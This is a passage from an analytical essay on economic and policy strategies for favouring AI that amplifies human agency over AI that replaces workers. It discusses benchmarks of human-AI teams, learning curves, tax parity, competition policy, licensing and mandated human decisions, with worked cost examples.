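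The economists also suggest competitive prizes, like those of the US defence research agency DARPA, so that officials don't have to choose a design in advance. China encourages fierce competition among the firms it subsidises, and most of them fail. The economists aren't sure that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the US.

Tadepalli objects that a grant or prize could not certify a tool such as the patent examiners' search software as good for workers, because the patent office might use the time it saves to hire fewer examiners.

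This objection is strong if the goal is more jobs or higher pay, but weaker if the goal is to increase the agency of the people who use the tool. A prize committee could test whether examiners catch more bad patents with the tool, whether they can explain their decisions, and how well they work when it is off. These tests would not protect a job applicant whom the patent office never hired, so a prize could reward only part of what matters.

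### Scoring people together with AI

Developers work hard to improve widely watched scores, most of which come from tests of AI working alone. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this steers the field towards replacing people. They want developers to report how well people perform with a model as well as how well the model performs alone.

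There is evidence that AI that amplifies human agency can differ from AI that displaces it. Bansal and colleagues found that the most accurate AI system can make a worse teammate, because people struggle to predict when it will be wrong. In a study of creative work, Chen and Chan found that a language model's comments on people's writing brought non-experts closer to the quality of experts. But experts did worse when the model did the writing, because they stayed too close to its version.

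Kulveit, Leech and colleagues propose measuring a human-AI team's results, how well the person and the AI work together, and the effects on the person, including learning, mental effort and a sense of control. They would keep cheap tests of AI alone for basic screening, use simulated people while developing a design, and save tests with real participants mostly for systems close to release. They also accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing on its own.

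Their suggested first benchmark would use real problems from open-source software projects. Some participants would work alone and others with an AI, either in real time or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also attempt the problems by itself. For each arrangement, researchers would record the number of problems solved, the time taken and the quality of the code. They would also check whether people accepted the AI's good suggestions and rejected its bad ones, and test participants without AI before and after the session.

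That last test is the part of the design most useful for human agency, because it could show whether help leaves people more or less capable. The paper proposes the design but includes no experiment, so we don't yet know how well the scores would work. Tests with people are slow and expensive, and participants differ in their skill with AI. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues reply that researchers could share the infrastructure, much as drug companies hire specialists to recruit patients for trials, and that measuring people's skill with AI would be a good start.

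A bigger problem is that if a leaderboard ranked models by how many problems teams solved, a developer could win with a model so capable that its human partner only had to watch. To avoid this, the ranking would have to factor in the effects on the person, not just display them alongside the scores. The benchmark could help developers build better collaborators. But employers could also use its results for AI working alone to see when a programmer no longer improved the outcome, and so decide when to stop using human-AI teams.

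Still, this strategy doesn't require a separate kind of model. Researchers could use the same test to compare two sets of instructions or two interfaces for one model, as Bastani and colleagues did in the Turkish school.

### Could amplifying AI follow the path of solar power?

Drago hopes that amplifying AI can follow the path of solar power, which became competitive partly because it got cheaper as producers made more of it. This pattern is called a learning curve. In a common version, each doubling of total output to date cuts the cost by the same percentage. Early subsidies can therefore create sales that lower the price, until the technology sells without subsidies.

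He gives two reasons why amplifying tools might improve faster than automation. Individuals who could buy such tools outnumber companies that want to automate, so the toolmakers could learn from more customers. Companies also like fixed cycles and predictable products, which slows their feedback to developers.

Demand would come from what Drago calls a countermarket, in which the harm from one product creates customers for another. He says Ozempic wouldn't sell so well without McDonald's. In the same way, people whose jobs are at risk should be willing to pay for tools that keep them competitive.

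One weakness of the comparison with solar power is that an assistant and an automation system may share a general model. Progress on that model would make both cheaper, whereas making more solar panels doesn't make coal plants cheaper.

Suppose an assistant costs $100 per job and an automation system costs $80, and both use the same model, which accounts for $60 of each. If subsidies double the assistant's total output three times, and each doubling cuts its costs by 20%, its costs fall to 0.8³, or 51.2%, of what they were.

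| Situation | Cost of the assistant | Cost of the automation system |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $80 |
| After three doublings, if the systems share nothing | $51.20 | $80 |
| After three doublings, if both use the cheaper model | $51.20 | $50.72 |

If the two products don't share a model, the assistant ends up much cheaper, as solar power might against coal. If they do, the subsidies nearly close the gap but leave the automation system slightly cheaper. A fourth doubling would put the assistant ahead, at $40.96 against $44.58, as long as the automation system's makers hadn't cut their other costs. Learning curves can therefore help the assistant even when the products share a model, but only through the parts they don't share, such as the interface or knowledge of how a particular profession works.

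Demand for amplifying tools may also be less reliable than Drago suggests. A self-employed translator can buy a better assistant, but a call-centre employee usually has to use what the employer provides. Even people who can choose may lose the means to pay. Drago acknowledges that the market would become much less attractive if ordinary people lost their purchasing power, and concludes that developers should build amplifying tools now. This is a good reason for urgency, but it also means demand could collapse when people most needed the tools.

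Drago also suggests appealing to researchers. He points out that very few people can advance the most capable AI, and that Meta reportedly had to raise its offer to one of them from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If he is right, persuading a few of them to change employers could have more effect than a large subsidy. But moving them to a project meant to amplify human agency would change AI's direction less if their work mostly improved general models.

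Unger and Narayanan also favour a bottom-up, market-driven approach. They say that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. These businesses could steer development towards AI that amplifies human agency without new laws. But a company that keeps its staff only because current agents fall short has good reason to try automation again with the next model.

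### Nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues list nine ways the US government could encourage AI that helps workers. Tadepalli divides eight of them into policies that would change AI as a technology and policies that would change the incentives to automate. He doesn't put the ninth, building expertise in government, in either group.

| Policy direction | What it would involve | Tadepalli's group |
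|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to favour AI that supports nurses, teachers and other staff | Technology |
| Expertise in government | Create a division that advises public agencies on AI | Not placed |
| Grants | Fund research on collaboration between people and AI | Technology |
| Competition for excellence | Offer prizes instead of ordering a fixed design | Technology |
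| Tax | Tax spending on workers and spending on software at equal rates | Incentives |
| Private competition | Scrutinise mergers and stop predatory pricing | Incentives |
| Worker voice | Give workers a say in how AI is developed and used | Incentives |
| Protection of expertise | Give people rights over work used to train AI | Incentives |
| Licensing | Let less specialised workers do more with the help of AI | Incentives |

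Tadepalli considers only the incentive policies coherent. He thinks some will probably be necessary. But he sees them as ways to redistribute AI's gains, and thinks it is misleading to call them support for a better kind of AI.

His division usefully separates policies that need someone to identify good AI from those that don't. But the division isn't sharp, because a change in incentives can also change what developers build. If a tax reform made it less profitable to replace staff, software companies would have more reason to build tools for staff to use.

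Public purchasing is also hard to classify as a policy that changes technology. Government insurance programmes paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and governments pay about 92% of the cost of schools. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from around 10% of hospitals to almost all of them in less than a decade. This is good evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly, but it doesn't show that governments can control how the technology affects people's work.

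However, a public hospital can do more than choose a product. Its contract could require the software to show a nurse the evidence before its recommendation, and the hospital's rules could give the nurse the final say. Because the hospital is both the buyer and the employer, it wouldn't have to predict how the economy would respond. It would need staff who understood AI well enough to write such a contract, which is a good reason to build AI expertise in government.

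### What tax reform would and wouldn't protect

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the United States taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in software to automate work.

Suppose a task costs $100 before tax if a person does it and $110 if software does it. With a 25% tax on labour and a 5% tax on software, the firm pays $125 for the person and $115.50 for the software, so it automates the task even though the software uses more resources. With a 15% tax on both, it pays $115 for the person and $126.50 for the software, so it keeps the person.

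If the software's cost fell to $80, the firm would automate under either system. Equal taxes would prevent the kind of wasteful automation Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so", but wouldn't protect workers from software that was actually cheaper. A government that wanted to keep people in those jobs would have to tax the software more heavily than labour and accept the loss of output.

### Competition, worker voice and licences

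Acemoglu and colleagues think dominant AI companies influence what everyone else builds, because start-ups make products that those companies might buy. Stricter competition policy could give other kinds of product a chance. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) makes a similar case for agents that answer to their users instead of to platforms. It calls for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards that let agents work together, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out rivals.

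These measures would help people choose an AI agent and leave a bad one. They might do little for employees, because competition also makes it costly for a firm to keep people in work that AI can do. A firm might replace its customer service team sooner if twenty companies sold AI agents for that work than if only two did.

Worker voice is more directly connected to agency. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that unions and other groups could press for limits on intrusive surveillance and on poorly tested AI that puts workers at risk. Tadepalli describes such policies as redistribution, and they do redistribute decisions, though he may not have meant the word that way. An employee who gains a say over how an AI system sets their schedule has more agency even if their pay stays the same.

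The economists also want to give people more control over the use of their expertise. They compare AI companies' use of writers' and artists' work with the music piracy of the Napster era, and note that few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them. Such rights would slow AI that displaces human agency, but they could also slow AI that amplifies it. To build agents that people can follow and correct, Unger and Narayanan need records of how experts work. Technicians could in principle license their records to the maker of the Assistant and refuse the maker of the Automator, but that distinction would be hard to enforce once a general model had been trained on the records.

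Looser licensing also has mixed effects. With good AI support, nurse practitioners could take on more of the work the law reserves for doctors, a change the American Medical Association has resisted for decades. Nurses would gain agency, as would patients who can't easily see a doctor. But licences help prevent an airline from putting untrained people in Automator hard hats. Loosening every licence would remove one of the few barriers that now separate the two uses.

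### Required human decisions and the incentive to evade them

Governments could also require that people, not AI, make certain decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, along with limits on AI's autonomy in some fields and on its ownership of assets. They also suggest taxing revenue from AI to support people's participation in important sectors.

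They note that all such measures are limited because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Suppose a law requires an insurer to have people decide claims that AI could decide equally well, and this costs the insurer an extra $5 million a year. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching a violation in any year, the fine has to exceed $50 million to make evasion unprofitable. If better AI raises the extra cost to $20 million a year, the fine has to exceed $200 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a rule could become ineffective as AI improves, even if its wording stays the same.

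The insurer might not have to break the law. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the business executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist. The recruiter approves the final choice, but the system has already filtered the candidates. A law that only required a person's approval would allow this. Lawmakers could instead require the recruiter to read a random sample of applications before seeing the list. That would protect the recruiter's judgement better, but it would cost more and so increase the incentive to evade the requirement.

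Competition between countries makes the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up AI's economic benefits to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly "stopgaps", though perhaps important ones on the way to something better.

A restriction might be worth having even if some ignore it. In Bostrom's terms, displacement seems more like damage to the ozone layer, which grows with the number of violators, than like an escaped self-replicating machine, where one violation is enough for disaster. If half of all hospitals kept their clinicians in charge, those clinicians would keep real influence whatever the other hospitals did. But the restriction would gradually fail if the hospitals that ignored it were cheaper and drew patients away from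 those that followed it.

### Which strategies survive if only the uses differ

Suppose the same general models will always serve both purposes, and only products, deployments and institutions differ. A government then couldn't speed up amplifying models while holding back displacing ones, or license the first kind and ban the second. Training a model to support people's agency would still improve its default behaviour, but it wouldn't create a lasting alternative if customers could easily undo it. The solar strategy would fail to the extent that its savings came from the shared model.

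Grants, prizes and team evaluations would still have a role, but a narrower one. They could improve interfaces, teaching materials and ways for people to check an agent's work, which probably have less spillover into AI that displaces agency than improvements in general capability do. A foundation that funded a more capable model, hoping people would use it well, would probably be funding both kinds of AI about equally.

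The most workable strategies target how AI is used, so they don't require anyone to classify models. Examples include an equal tax on labour and software, a hospital's rule about who makes the final decision, a union agreement about surveillance, and restrictions on particular uses, such as autonomy certificates for particular products. But these strategies need continual upkeep. As the shared model improves, replacing people becomes more profitable, so following any rule that keeps them in charge means giving up more. Governments would have to keep strengthening such rules just to preserve their effect.

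Slowing AI progress as a whole doesn't require separability either. Buterin moved partway towards this in a 2025 follow-up to his essay, where he discussed an emergency way to temporarily reduce the world's available computing power. A slowdown would delay the Assistant along with the Automator, so people would wait longer for tools that could help them. But hospitals, unions and legislatures would have more time to decide who should be in charge before replacing people became much cheaper than keeping them.
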